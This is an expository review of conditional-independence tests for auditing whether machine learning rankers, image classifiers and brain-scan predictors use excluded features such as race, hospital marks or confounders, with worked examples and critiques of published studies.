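The paper is inconsistent about what γ = 1 means. According to its description of the design, Z is independent of A, but according to its discussion of the results, Z contains all the information in A, which would mean a good test should find conditional independence. The formula supports the first description, because the A′ term vanishes at γ = 1. Even at γ = 0, the noise keeps Z from revealing A exactly, so a correct test should reject conditional independence at every value of γ whenever β is above zero.

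Condor behaved this way, with p-values that were high at β = 0 and low or borderline at every higher β. A nearest-neighbour test of conditional mutual information did about as well. KCI falsely rejected in two cases with β = 0. Ferrara and colleagues also count KCI as failing at γ = 1 in the smaller version. If they mean that it rejected there when β was above zero, the rejection was correct.

They also tested partial distance correlation, which combines three ordinary distance correlations d in the way that partial correlation combines ordinary ones:

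(d_AY − d_AZ · d_YZ) / √((1 − d_AZ²)(1 − d_YZ²)).

It rejected everywhere except at β = γ = 0, so it raised false alarms whenever β = 0 and γ was nonzero. All these results are p-values rather than rejection rates over many repeated datasets, so they show how the methods compare but don't establish that Condor's false alarm rate is 5%.

### Real people, constructed rankings

In the next experiments, Ferrara and colleagues used real features from two datasets but constructed the rankings themselves. COMPAS has records of 6,172 criminal defendants, and Adult has demographic and work information on 48,842 people. For each dataset, they trained one classifier to predict the recorded outcome (reoffending or high income) from the legitimate features and another to predict it from the excluded features. They combined the two predictions with weights 1 − β and β, respectively, added noise, and sorted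 people by the result.

As β increased, Condor, KCI and partial distance correlation all rejected more strongly. The test of conditional mutual information did not, although it had worked on the synthetic data.

A control experiment replaced the excluded feature with random noise. Condor's p-values stayed high at every β, while KCI and partial distance correlation rejected conditional independence. Those rejections are false alarms only if the random column played no part in building the ranking. This control is easy for Condor because the distribution of a random column doesn't depend on Z, so Condor's redraws are almost exactly right. For race or sex, the auditor has to estimate how the feature varies with nine or twelve others, and a poor estimate could cause false alarms.

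### The two-by-two table

Condor tests for dependence given Z. Ferrara and colleagues pair it with a kernel test of whether A and Y are independent overall, and read a causal verdict from the two results:

| | Independent given Z | Dependent given Z |
|---|---|---|
| Independent overall | No influence | "Causally impossible" |
| Dependent overall | Indirect influence: A → Z → Y | Direct influence: A → Y |

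They prove that these verdicts follow from three assumptions: Z affects the ranking, the ranking does not affect Z, and nothing causes A. To do so, they examine every path between A and Y in the causal graph. Holding Z fixed blocks a path if Z is the middle of a chain or fork on it, and can open a path if Z is a collider on it. In the bottom left cell, for instance, holding Z fixed blocks an open path, so Z must either be the middle of a chain or lie on a path that starts from a common cause of A and Z. The third assumption rules out a common cause, so Z must be the middle of a chain.

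**Z affects the ranking.** Ferrara and colleagues justify this by arguing that the ranking algorithm has no information apart from the legitimate and forbidden features. Their proof needs this claim, which is much stronger than an arrow from Z to Y. An unrecorded input can lead to the conclusion that A has a direct influence even when the model ignores A, as with the two lender models that could not be distinguished from any log.

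An unrecorded input can make a ranking depend on group given the recorded qualifications, even if the input has the same distribution in both groups. Suppose a firm ranks applicants by an exam result, which the log contains, and by a reference letter, which it doesn't. Ability determines both and is equally distributed in the two groups, but group 1 went to worse schools and scores 5 points lower at the same ability. A member of group 1 with 70 points then has the ability of a member of group 0 with 75, and a better letter than a member of group 0 with 70. The firm will rank the member of group 1 higher than the member of group 0 with the same score, and the auditor will find that the ranking depends on group given the exam result. The exam result is a collider, since both group and ability affect it.

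**The ranking does not affect Z.** This holds if the log contains the features as the model received them. It fails if the employer later updates the files, for example to add experience that top-ranked applicants gained after being hired.

**Nothing causes A.** This is plausible for race or sex, but false for religion in the earlier example, where the region people grew up in shaped both their religion and their earnings. The bottom left cell would then contain a feature that influences nothing. Who applies also matters, because if women apply only when they are highly qualified and men apply regardless, sex and qualifications correlate in the log even if being a woman does not change anybody's qualifications.

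The theorem doesn't list faithfulness as an assumption, but its proof relies on it. The proof uses the independence of A and Y to rule out any open path between them, but the effects of two open paths could cancel. A model trained to equalise the groups' overall results can therefore fall in the "impossible" cell. Cancellation can also hide indirect influence in the top left cell, for example if members of one group have lower exam results but more experience and the two differences offset each other. Proposition 6 shows that the verdict of direct influence doesn't need faithfulness when the log contains every input.

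### Verdicts from two imperfect tests

The table is stated in terms of independence, but a test that finds no dependence does not establish independence. On the COMPAS rankings, every method gave the verdict "no influence" when β was below 0.5. Ferrara and colleagues constructed these rankings so that the excluded features directly affected them at every β above zero. The verdicts for β between 0 and 0.5 are therefore misses, although Ferrara and colleagues call them correct.

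The misses may be less serious than a β of nearly 0.5 suggests, since β is a weight and not a share of the variation in the ranking. Suppose that predictions from the legitimate features have a standard deviation of 0.2, that predictions from race and sex have one of 0.06, and that the two are unrelated. At β = 0.4, the protected part would then supply only 4% of the variance of their sum:

(0.4 × 0.06)² / ((0.4 × 0.06)² + (0.6 × 0.2)²) = 0.04.

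Some of the COMPAS verdicts were "indirect influence" at intermediate values of β and "direct influence" at higher values. But raising β doesn't create indirect influence, because it reduces the weight on Z and leaves the relationship between A and Z unchanged. A simpler explanation is that the overall test detected the growing dependence before the conditional test did. An auditor who finds "indirect influence" should therefore check how much direct influence the conditional test could have missed.

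On the Adult dataset, every method except the conditional mutual information test reported direct influence. That test was also the only one to put rankings in the impossible cell.

Finally, Ferrara and colleagues applied Condor to five existing datasets: Adult, COMPAS, and datasets on law students, secondary school pupils and stress. They took the rankings from each dataset's target column, which holds the outcome that researchers normally train models to predict, not the output of a deployed model. Most excluded features received the verdict "no influence", but race in Adult received "direct influence". Many unrecorded things affect a person's income, and income can affect recorded features such as working hours, so two of the theorem's assumptions fail. The result for Adult is evidence that race helps predict income even after accounting for the other recorded features, but it isn't an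 audit of a ranking system.

### Choosing the legitimate features

Even a perfect test with complete data can mislead if the auditor holds the wrong features fixed. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) describes two such mistakes.

If the list of legitimate qualifications leaves out a feature such as an applicant's payment history, omitted-variable bias can make a lender that ignores race appear to use it, as leaving out savings did in the earlier example.

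Holding too many qualifications fixed can hide the discrimination an auditor is looking for. In 1955 the Duke Power Company in the United States began to require a high school diploma for promotion, which left far fewer Black employees eligible. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court found that the requirement had little relation to job performance and was therefore illegal. An auditor who compared only employees with the same education could have found no racial gap, because that comparison holds the requirement itself fixed. This error is called included-variable bias. It can also hide intentional discrimination. When lenders refused mortgages in minority neighbourhoods, a practice known as redlining, they treated borrowers from the same neighbourhood alike whatever their race, so an auditor who held neighbourhood fixed could have missed the discrimination.

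Some features could belong on either list. A postcode is a proxy for race where neighbourhoods are segregated, but it may also give a car insurer legitimate information, such as the local accident rate.

The size of a measured disparity can depend on which features are held fixed. Jung and colleagues analysed 2.2 million stops of pedestrians by New York police. Officers made these decisions, but testing a model involves the same choice of which features to hold fixed. Officers frisked 44% of the white pedestrians they stopped, 57% of the Black ones and 58% of the Hispanic ones. With no features held fixed, the odds of a frisk were about 1.7 times as high for Black and Hispanic pedestrians as for white pedestrians. Holding fixed everything that officers recorded before the frisk reduced the ratio to about 1.2.

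Jung and colleagues propose holding only one qualification fixed, the estimated risk. A frisk is meant to find weapons, so they use all the recorded information, including race, to estimate the probability that frisking a given person would find one. They then compare how often officers frisked people of different races with the same estimated risk. A postcode or a suspicious bulge affects the comparison only as far as it helps to predict a weapon.

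They checked this approach in a simulation based on the New York data, in which race had no direct effect on the probability of a frisk. At equal risk, Black pedestrians still had 1.6 times the odds of a frisk and Hispanic pedestrians 1.7 times, because the simulated officers responded to features that were poor guides to who had a weapon. In a regression that held every feature fixed, frisk rates were comparable for all groups. This result was correct about direct influence but missed the unjustified disparity, which the risk-based regression recovered almost exactly. In the real data, the disparities were also substantially larger at equal risk than with every feature held fixed.

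Holding risk fixed requires a measurable objective, such as finding weapons or getting loans repaid. University admissions have no single such objective. Even for weapons, the outcome is known only for people whom officers frisked. Jung and colleagues assume that people with the same recorded features had the same risk whether or not they were frisked. This would be false if officers acted on evasive answers that they did not record, and the estimated risk would then be too high for people who were not frisked. Jung and colleagues therefore also suppose that an unrecorded yes-or-no factor affected both the decision to frisk and the risk, and they recompute the disparities for a range of plausible effect sizes. Their findings appeared to hold even when these effects were substantial.

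An older method does not require a list of legitimate qualifications. In 1993 the economist Gary Becker proposed comparing the results of favourable decisions between groups. If minority borrowers repay more often than white borrowers, the lender has probably held them to a higher standard. Jung and colleagues give a counterexample. Suppose white applicants have either a 95% or a 50% chance of repaying, and Black applicants have either a 99% or a 50% chance. A lender that approves everyone with a chance of at least 90% applies the same rule to both groups, but 95% of its white borrowers and 99% of its Black borrowers repay.

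For a trained model, an auditor can run the same test with two lists of features to hold fixed. The short list contains only features with a good justification, and the long list contains every logged input except A. If the test rejects independence with the short list but not with the long one, the likely explanation is a proxy, such as the hair colour in the earlier loan example. The auditor can then remove inputs from the long list one at a time to see which removal brings the dependence back. The auditor still needs to report an interval for the size of the effect when the test does not reject with the long list.

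### Mismeasured qualifications

An audit that controls for the right qualifications can still wrongly conclude that a model uses group membership if the log measures one of those qualifications imprecisely. Suppose a firm scores applicants by their skill, which it observes closely during a week of trial work, and ignores their group. The auditor's log contains only the result of a one-hour test. Skill is normally distributed within each group, with a mean of 1 in group 0 and 0 in group 1 and a standard deviation of 1 in both. The test result is skill plus unrelated, normally distributed noise. The test's reliability, the share of the variance in results within a group that comes from skill, is 0.8.

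Given a test result x, the expected skill is

(group average) + 0.8 · (x − group average).

For x = 1, that is 1 in group 0 and 0.8 in group 1. A high result from a group with a lower average is more likely to be partly luck. The firm's scores for applicants with the same test result therefore differ by 0.2 between the groups, although the firm scores everyone by skill alone. In general, the remaining gap is

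(1 − reliability) · (difference between the group averages).

With 1,000 applicants, half from each group, a gap of 0.2 is more than six times its standard error, so a test would almost certainly reject the null hypothesis. Better regressions or more records would not help, because the gap really exists in the log.

This problem doesn't arise if the firm's model takes the one-hour test itself as input, because the log then contains exactly what the model received. An auditor should therefore ask for the exact inputs the model received, even if a more accurate record of people's qualifications exists. The risk is greatest when staff make part of the decision, or when the model receives a detailed file that the log reduces to a few columns.

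If the auditor can't get the original inputs, a second measurement of the qualification helps. Averaging two tests that each have a reliability of 0.8 and unrelated errors raises the reliability to 0.89, which reduces the false gap from 0.2 to 0.11. The correlation between the two tests within a group also estimates the reliability of each. An auditor who knows the reliability can calculate the gap that measurement error would produce and treat only the part of the observed gap that exceeds it as evidence.

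This calculation assumes that the error is the same in both groups. If the one-hour test also underestimates everyone in group 1 by 0.5, an applicant from group 1 with a result of 1 has an expected skill of 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2. The firm would then appear to favour group 1 by 0.2.

### When the log lacks the excluded feature

Companies often don't record race or religion, sometimes because the law discourages it. An auditor may then infer group membership from names or postcodes. Suppose the applicants at each qualification level are split equally between two groups, and the inference is right for 80% of each group. If the model approves one group 8 percentage points more often than the other at the same qualification level, the approval gap between the inferred groups is only (0.8 − 0.2) × 8 = 4.8 points. The auditor would need about 2.8 times as many records to have the same power as with the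 true groups.

Such errors can hide discrimination but not falsely indicate it, as long as they are unrelated to the output. If the auditor infers race from postcodes and the model uses postcodes for a legitimate reason, the inferred race will predict the output even where true race does not. Holding postcode fixed too removes this false alarm, but everyone with the same postcode has the same inferred race, so positivity fails and the test has no people of different inferred races to compare. The auditor needs a source of information about race that the model doesn't use, such as a survey of some of the applicants.

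*Interventional Fairness with Indirect Knowledge of Unobserved Protected Attributes* (2021) describes a way to find proxies without inferring anyone's group. It relies on complaints, such as a manager flagging a strong applicant whom a screening tool has ranked low. The method assumes the flagged cases all come from the same disadvantaged group. Suppose race affects both postcode and writing style. If race is unrecorded, the two stay correlated among all applicants, whatever other features the auditor holds fixed. Among the flagged applicants race is constant, so the correlation can disappear. The method runs conditional independence tests on every pair of features and labels both as proxies if they show this pattern.

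The features people use to decide whom to flag are an exception. Flagging is a collider, so two such features can become correlated among the flagged cases. The method can therefore recognise a pair of proxies only if at least one of them did not influence the flagging. It also assumes faithfulness.

In practice, the method's weak point is likely to be a shortage of complaints. It counts a pair of features as proxies partly because a test on the flagged cases finds no dependence between them, but with only a few dozen cases, a test will often miss a dependence that exists. For example, if education affects the salary that applicants ask for, the two are dependent in the full log whatever else the auditor holds fixed. A test on 30 complaints could easily miss that dependence, and the method would then label both features as proxies for race.

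## Holding the correct answer fixed: image classifiers and medical predictors

An auditor of an image classifier rarely has a list of legitimate features to hold fixed. But the records often contain the correct answer for each case, such as a diagnosis that a biopsy confirmed. Several research groups therefore hold this true label fixed instead. If L is the label, their null hypothesis is

Y ⊥ A | L.

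For an X-ray classifier that must ignore a hospital's mark, this means its outputs have the same distribution with and without the mark among patients who have pneumonia, and also among patients who don't.

### A causal graph of training and prediction

The argument for this test comes from a computer-vision group in Jena, Germany. Reimers, Runge and Denzler, in *Determining the Relevance of Features for Deep Neural Networks* (2020), draw a causal graph that includes the model's training. A training function turns a set of labelled pictures into the model's weights, and an inference function turns the weights and a new picture into an output. The label determines what kind of pictures occur, both in the training set and afterwards. They divide each new picture into the feature under test, A, and the rest, which they define as all features independent of A. The graph then has these arrows:

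- L → A
- L → rest of the picture → Y
- L → training set → weights → Y

Reimers and colleagues test whether there is also an arrow A → Y using Reichenbach's common cause principle, which states that if two variables are dependent, one causes the other or something else causes both. The output Y cannot cause A, and the only common cause in the graph is L. Holding L fixed blocks both routes through it, so if A and Y are still dependent, the arrow A → Y must exist. Reimers and colleagues then count the feature as used, without needing to list or measure any other variables.

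They tried this on a network whose workings they could inspect. Each picture showed either a box or a cross, with a little random noise in every pixel. The network had one filter of 3 × 2 pixels and based its output on the filter's best match anywhere in the picture, so it could detect only one small pattern. After training on 10,000 pictures, it made no mistakes on new ones.

Seven patterns of this size appear in every box and in no cross. The researchers recorded how well each pattern matched each picture. All seven sets of scores correlated almost perfectly with the output, with r² of 0.978 or more, so the researchers could not tell from correlation which pattern the network had learned. A partial correlation test that held the class fixed rejected independence only for the pattern that matched the filter. The other six had p-values from 0.384 to 0.980.

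### What the label leaves in place

Pictures of the same class in this example differ only in their noise, which is independent from pixel to pixel, so the seven patterns are nearly independent of one another once the class is known. In real pictures, features are often related even within a class.

Suppose 200 patients have pneumonia, half of them severe cases, and most of the severe cases go to a hospital that marks its X-rays. The classifier ignores the mark and detects 90% of severe cases and 60% of mild ones.

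| Patients with pneumonia | Marked X-ray | Unmarked X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 72 of 80 detected (90%) | 18 of 20 detected (90%) |
| Mild | 12 of 20 detected (60%) | 48 of 80 detected (60%) |
| All | 84 of 100 detected (84%) | 66 of 100 detected (66%) |

All 200 patients have the same label, yet the detection rates differ by 18 percentage points, with a p-value of about 0.003. An auditor who applied the Jena group's rule would conclude that the classifier uses the mark, even though erasing it would not change any output. Holding the label fixed removes only the correlation that the label causes. It leaves the correlation caused by severity, which plays the same role here as the unrecorded savings did in the lender's log.

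In a large dataset, even a weak relationship within a class is enough to get A flagged. If the output depends on A only through another feature B, and the relationships are linear, the correlation between A and the output within a class equals the correlation between A and B times the correlation between B and the output. With 10,000 pictures, a linear test at the 0.01 threshold has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.034. If B correlates at 0.7 with the output and at 0.05 with A, the correlation between A and the output is 0.035, so the test will usually flag A.

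The thesis *Understanding Deep Learning* (Reimers, 2023) includes an example with real data in which this problem happens not to arise. It gives the weights and 40-yard sprint times of 20 American football players and considers two classifiers, one using only weight and the other only sprint time. Across all 20 players the two features correlate at 0.94, because linemen are heavy and slow and wide receivers are light and fast. Among players in the same kind of position, the correlation is −0.01. Holding the label fixed therefore removes practically all of the correlation, and the conditional test can identify which feature each classifier uses.

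Reimers and colleagues exclude the problem by defining the rest of the picture to contain only features independent of A. Strictly, the argument needs independence within each class, because features that share the label as a cause are normally dependent overall. The assumption covers different versions of the same feature. If a model computes its output from x³, nobody can say whether it really uses x or x³, and Reimers and colleagues accept that the test will flag both.

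It does not cover two separate things that tend to occur together, like a hospital's mark and severe illness. Severity is not independent of the mark, so it does not belong to the rest of the picture as they define it. Severity can be split into a part that the mark predicts and a remainder. A classifier that responds to severity responds to both parts, and in that sense "uses" the mark, regardless of what would happen if someone erased it. Penzel, Reimers and colleagues acknowledge in *Investigating Neural Network Training on a Feature Level using Conditional Independence* (2022) that the method detects whether the model uses any information contained in a feature, but cannot show that changing the feature would change the prediction.

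The method can also miss a feature that the model relies on. If every patient with pneumonia had a marked X-ray and no healthy patient did, a classifier could base its output on the mark alone and still pass the test, because no two patients with the same label would differ in the mark. This is a failure of positivity. The better a feature predicts the label, the less it varies within a class, so the most predictive shortcuts are the hardest to detect.

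### Photographs and birds

Reimers and colleagues next tested two published classifiers, ML-GCN and SRN, on MS COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Each classifier gives a score for each of 80 kinds of object. They used RCoT, a fast approximation to the kernel test, to test whether the score depended on the object's size and position, with a threshold of 0.001.

| Feature of the object | Classes flagged for ML-GCN | Classes flagged for SRN |
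|---|---|---|
| Area | 73 of 80 | 69 of 80 |
| Left or right half | 1 | 1 |
| Horizontal position | 10 | 16 |
| Top or bottom half | 25 | 32 |
| Vertical position | 51 | 54 |
| Direction from the centre | 24 | 31 |

If the test works as intended, ten rows of 80 tests each should produce fewer than one false alarm in total at this threshold, so most of these dependences are probably real. The low counts for left and right make sense, at least for ML-GCN, because its developers flipped training pictures horizontally at random. The counts for vertical position are harder to interpret, because objects low in a photograph tend to be close to the camera and therefore large. A classifier that responds only to size could therefore be flagged for vertical position too.

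Reimers and colleagues prefer ML-GCN because its output depends on position for fewer classes. Size alone doesn't readily explain this difference, since ML-GCN was flagged for size more often than SRN. They also suggest that ML-GCN may recognise toasters and hairdryers by their surroundings, because area was not flagged for these objects. But each object appears in fewer than 75 pictures, compared with an average of 1,267, so the test may have had too little power.

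Their next test used 120 photographs of two similar birds, the white-crowned sparrow and the white-throated sparrow. Birdwatchers tell them apart by the white-throated sparrow's white throat and the yellow spots in front of its eyes. The researchers tested whether a classifier's output depended on the area or colour of these markings, got p-values from 0.330 to 0.446, and concluded that the classifier used neither.

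This conclusion is too strong. With 120 photographs, even a linear test has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation within a species only if the correlation is about 0.25 or larger. More importantly, the species determines whether a bird has the markings, so with the species held fixed, the test could detect only a response to how large or how yellow a marking looked in a particular photograph. A classifier that checked only whether the yellow spots were present would have passed.

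### Skin lesions

The group's most extensive audit examined skin lesion classifiers. In the 2020 paper, they tested whether one classifier used the symmetry of a lesion's outline. They found that it did for seborrhoeic keratosis, a benign growth (p = 0.022), but not for melanoma (p = 0.632). They report this as a result on the HAM10000 dataset, but the images came from the validation set of a 2017 competition.

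A year later, Reimers, Penzel and colleagues (2021) reported the reverse in *Conditional dependence tests reveal the usage of ABCD rule features*. They trained nine melanoma networks and six keratosis networks by the same recipe as the earlier classifier. They also trained a small version of a competition-winning ensemble, which averages the outputs of several networks to score eight diagnoses. The tests flagged all nine melanoma networks for asymmetry and none of the keratosis networks. The later result is more credible because it rests on about 10,000 images and agrees across all 15 networks, whereas the earlier one depends on a single p-value not far below 0.05.

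The study covers 12 features and applies three tests at a threshold of 0.01: partial correlation, a kernel test, and a test of whether a decision tree can predict one variable from another. It counts a feature as used if at least two tests reject independence. Four of the features come from the ABCD rule, which dermatologists use to recognise melanoma: asymmetry, border, colour and dermoscopic structures (patterns visible under a skin microscope). The authors think another four should play no part in a diagnosis.

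| Feature | Melanoma networks flagged (of 9) | Keratosis networks flagged (of 6) | Ensemble outputs flagged (of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetry | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Border | 9 | 0 | 6 |
| Number of colours | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Dermoscopic structures | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Patient's age | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| Patient's sex | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Skin colour | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Coloured patches beside the lesion | 9 | 5 | 8 |

These counts follow the individual test results in the paper, which for dermoscopic structures differ slightly from the totals in its text.

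The remaining four features served as a check, because they should carry little or no information about the diagnosis. They were the lesion's orientation, its symmetry about a random axis, the handwritten digit that its outline most resembles, and the image's number in the archive. The majority rule flagged only 3 of the 92 combinations of feature and output, so the method rarely raises false alarms for features unrelated to anything else in the picture. The check is much weaker evidence about features such as age, which are related to many other things.

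Two of the three flags were for the archive number. Penzel and colleagues later explained that numbers run consecutively within each source of images, so the number is a proxy for the source. None of the networks takes the number as input, but they can respond to anything that differs between sources.

The result for coloured patches is the most worrying, because a patch stuck beside a mole has nothing to do with whether the mole is cancerous. More than 9,000 of the 10,000 images in this test came from a study of moles in children, where such patches are common, and every image with a patch shows a benign lesion. Among benign lesions, patches are therefore correlated with young skin and with the equipment used in that study, so the test would also flag a network that responded only to those features. The result is still plausible, because earlier researchers mapped the image areas that influenced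 another skin lesion model and found that it responded to the patches.

Age has a similar problem. If the label only distinguishes melanoma from everything else, the non-melanoma class includes both ordinary moles and keratoses, and keratoses are far more common in older people. The scores of a network that rates keratoses higher than moles would then depend on age within that class, even if the network could not detect ageing in the skin itself.

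The 2021 paper acknowledges that meaningful features are not independent of each other, and that whoever defines a feature decides what information goes into it. The length of a lesion's border, for example, contains information about its area. These choices can change whether a classifier is flagged. Few classifiers were flagged for the number of colours in a lesion, but according to Reimers's thesis, many were flagged for a colour measure that included brightness and saturation.

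### Feature use during training

Penzel and colleagues repeated the tests throughout training to see when networks start or stop using a feature. They combined two kernel tests and the nearest-neighbour test by majority vote, again at the 0.01 threshold.

In the simplest experiment, a network received 100 numbers, of which only the first and last helped to identify the class. At the start, the tests flagged 26% of the inputs. After 13 rounds of training, the network had learned a roughly straight boundary between the classes, and the tests flagged three inputs. After 45 rounds, they flagged only the two informative ones. This result is trustworthy because the irrelevant inputs were independent of everything else.

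The next network learned to distinguish handwritten threes from eights. The features were each picture's similarities to 20 typical pictures, ten of digits and ten of clothes. The nearest-neighbour test flagged nearly all of them throughout training. By majority vote, the network ended up using about as many clothing features as digit features, and it seemed to rely on similarity to a six. The paper suggests noise or stopping training too early as possible causes. Another possible explanation is correlation within classes, since all 20 similarities come from the same pixels and an eight with a large lower loop may also look more like a six.

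Finally, they trained two copies of a network to recognise melanoma in more than 33,000 images. One copy started from random weights and the other from weights learned on ordinary photographs. Testing flagged both for colour, the archive number and all four features that should play no part. The pretrained copy seemed to rely more on the lesion's border, and the randomly initialised one on dermoscopic structures. A second random start gave very similar results. The contrast between the copies is better evidence than either result alone, because correlations among features in the test images are the same for both. It indicates that the copies respond to different things, though not necessarily to the named features.

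### Cauliflowers

In *Analyzing the Behavior of Cauliflower Harvest-Readiness Models by Investigating Feature Relevances* (2023), Penzel, Kierdorf and colleagues applied the method to drone pictures of cauliflowers. They compared a model that predicts whether a plant is ready for harvest with an adjusted version that reverses predictions that look unreliable. The adjustment raised accuracy from 72% to 88%. They tested eight features on 194 pictures.

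Both models were flagged for the diameter of the cauliflower's head and the picture's brightness, and the original model was also flagged for the recording date. Neither was flagged for the plant's diameter, its location in the field or the amount of weeds. A network never trained on cauliflowers was not flagged for anything.

Farmers judge readiness by head diameter, so the authors take this as a sign that the models learned the right feature. But leaves hide the head in the pictures, and a larger head would not change the output if the picture stayed the same. The models must respond to something visible that correlates with head size. This is therefore a real example of the method flagging a feature that has no direct influence on the output.

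The paper points out that date and brightness were also related to each other, because the weather differed between recording days. The original model may therefore have used only one of them, or neither. The label is also coarse. A plant three days from harvest and one two weeks away can both count as "not ready", and the closer one probably has a later date and a larger head. Any model that tracks growth within that class would depend on both date and head size.

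The adjustment may not have removed the dependence on recording date, even though the adjusted model passed the test for it. The model's scores still rose with the date, though less steeply, and 194 pictures may be too few to detect a weak trend.

The Computer Vision Group Jena has since begun to change the images themselves. Its project page, *Understanding Deep Learning*, lists a 2024 paper that uses synthetic interventions to study how facial symmetry affects facial expression classifiers.

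### The partial confounder test

Researchers who predict illness or intelligence from brain scans face the same question about age, head motion or the scanner, which they call confounders. Spisak (2022), in *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models*, proposes the partial confounder test for it. The null hypothesis is again that the output is independent of the confounder given the true value of the target. The test builds on conditional permutation, so it shuffles the confounder but preserves its relationship with the target:

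1. Model the distribution of the confounder given the target. For a numerical confounder, fit a smooth curve and assume normally distributed errors around it. For a categorical one, use multinomial logistic regression, which estimates the probability of each category.
2. Pair up the records at random and decide for each pair whether to swap the confounder values. For records i and j, the odds of a swap are q(aⱼ | lᵢ) q(aᵢ | lⱼ) / [q(aᵢ | lᵢ) q(aⱼ | lⱼ)], where a is the confounder, l is the target and q is the density from step 1. Repeat with new pairs, 50 times by default, to get one permutation.
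3. Produce 1,000 such permutations, and compute R², the share of variance explained, between the output and the confounder for the real data and for each permutation.
4. The p-value is the share of permutations with an R² at least as large as the real one.

The test suits trained models because it makes no assumption about how their outputs are distributed, and it does not require retraining them.

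In Spisak's simulations, the new test's false alarm rate stayed near 5% with curved relationships and moderately skewed data, but not with extremely skewed data. Partial correlation of ranks, a common alternative, raised too many false alarms even when the data were only slightly nonlinear and non-normal. With 1,000 records, the new test detected a confounder that explained about 4% of the output's variance at least 94% of the time. With 100 records, its detection rate was between 75% and 98% for a confounder that explained about 12% of the variance.

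Spisak then applied the test to brain scans of 1,865 people. One model predicted the intelligence scores of 999 healthy adults, and another predicted which of 866 people had an autism diagnosis. Spisak also tried cleaning the data before training, either by regressing the confounder out of each brain measurement or by using ComBat, a method for removing differences between batches of data.

| Target and confounder | R² of confounder with target | R² of confounder with output, uncleaned | p-value, uncleaned | p-value after regression | p-value after ComBat |
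|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence, scanning batch | 0.032 | 0.071 | < 0.0001 | 1.0 | 0.65 |
| Intelligence, age | 0.011 | 0.034 | < 0.0001 | 0.95 | 0.16 |
| Autism, imaging centre | 0.019 | 0.169 | < 0.0001 | 1.0 | 0.009 |
| Autism, head motion | 0.028 | 0.111 | < 0.0001 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

Without cleaning, all four confounders were more closely related to the model's output than to the target. ComBat reduced the dependence on imaging centre but did not remove it.

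The test can reject even if the model does not detect traces of motion in the scan. People with more pronounced autism may move more in the scanner and also have more distinctive brain connections. The predictions of a model that used only those connections would then be statistically dependent on motion among people with the same diagnosis. Spisak mainly wants to know whether a model will work in other populations, and both this indirect dependence and direct detection of motion can be a problem there. An auditor who needs to know what the model responds to has to tell the two apart.

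In *Can we predict sleep health based on brain features?*, Raimondo, Bi and colleagues (2026) ran the test on a much larger dataset. They used 4,677 brain measurements from 28,088 people in the UK Biobank, a health study, to predict seven sleep traits such as insomnia, snoring and napping. The predictions were poor, with balanced accuracies of 0.50 to 0.59, where 0.50 is chance. The test showed that the best models' outputs depended on age and sex (p < 0.001) for every trait except whether someone is a morning or an evening person.

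They also ran Spisak's full confounder test, which reverses the roles and tests whether the output still depends on the target once the confounder is known. It rejected independence for every model, so age and sex did not fully explain the predictions. But models given only age and sex did about as well for most traits, so the scans added little for those traits. With so many people, even a tiny dependence can be statistically significant. Ageing also changes the brain measurements themselves, so the partial test cannot distinguish a model that in effect estimates a person's age from one that responds to brain changes that matter for sleep and also come with age.

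### The same condition as a fairness criterion

The null hypothesis Y ⊥ A | L is also a definition of fairness called equalized odds. For yes-or-no outputs, it requires both groups to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. The pneumonia classifier violates it because it misses 34% of pneumonia patients with unmarked X-rays but only 16% of those with marked ones.

An auditor can use this comparison to test whether error rates are equal, without a causal graph. The patients with unmarked X-rays are worse off whatever the classifier responds to. Concluding that the classifier uses the mark also requires the assumption about independent features, which is false in this example.

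A model can also satisfy equalized odds while using the excluded feature, through the same kind of cancellation as in the lender's model after the fairness penalty. If a developer lowered every detection probability by 9 percentage points for marked X-rays and raised it by 9 for unmarked ones, both groups would have an overall detection rate of 75%. If healthy patients in both groups were also flagged at equal rates, the classifier would pass the test, even though the mark would affect its output for every patient with pneumonia.

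Reimers's thesis recommends training networks to satisfy this condition by penalizing dependence on the excluded feature with the true label held fixed. It proves that, under certain assumptions about how the bias arises, an optimal classifier meets the condition but is not independent of the feature overall. After such training, a test of the same null hypothesis can check whether the penalty worked, but it cannot establish that the network ignores the feature.

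When A is related to the label, an output that predicts the label generally cannot be independent of A both overall and at a fixed label. Spisak's results for intelligence may contain an example. The R² with scanning batch was 0.032 for intelligence itself and 0.0 for the output after regression. If batch is treated as a number, coded so that intelligence rises with it, and all relationships are linear, this implies a partial correlation of about −0.065 between batch and output at equal intelligence, so the cleaning would have overcorrected slightly. The partial confounder test gave a p-value of 1.0 because it detects only associations that are too strong. To detect overcorrection for a numerical confounder, an auditor can replace R² with the signed correlation and run a two-sided test.

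## Causal discovery algorithms applied to model outputs

In every audit so far, someone had to decide in advance what to hold fixed, whether the legitimate features, the true label or every other input. Constraint-based causal discovery algorithms test for independence while holding many sets of variables fixed in turn, and look for causal graphs that would produce the independences they find. The best known are PC, named after its inventors, Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, and FCI (fast causal inference), which allows for hidden common causes.

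### PC on four variables

Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes (2019), in *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models*, explain PC with a four-variable example that translates easily to lending. Suppose that group (A) and age (G) are unrelated, that both affect income (H), and that the model's decision (Y) depends only on income. If every test gives the right answer, PC recovers this graph as follows:

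1. Connect every pair of variables, which gives six edges without arrowheads.
2. Remove the edge between any two variables that are independent with nothing held fixed. This removes A – G. PC records that the set that separated them was empty.
3. For each remaining edge, hold fixed one neighbour of either end and test again. Given income, the decision is independent of both group and age, so A – Y and G – Y go. This leaves A – H, G – H and H – Y.
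4. Repeat with two neighbours, then three, until no variable has enough neighbours left. Nothing more goes here.
5. Look for colliders. Group and age both have an edge to income but not to each other, and income was not in the set that separated them. Income must therefore be a collider: A → H ← G.
6. Work out further arrowheads. Income did separate group from the decision, so it is not a collider between those two. Since the arrow from group already points into income, the other edge must point out of it: H → Y.

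PC often can't direct every edge. If the log contains only group (A), income (H) and the decision (Y), the only independence is between group and the decision given income, so PC returns A – H – Y. The auditor can direct the edge H → Y because the output cannot affect an input, but the edge between group and income stays undirected.

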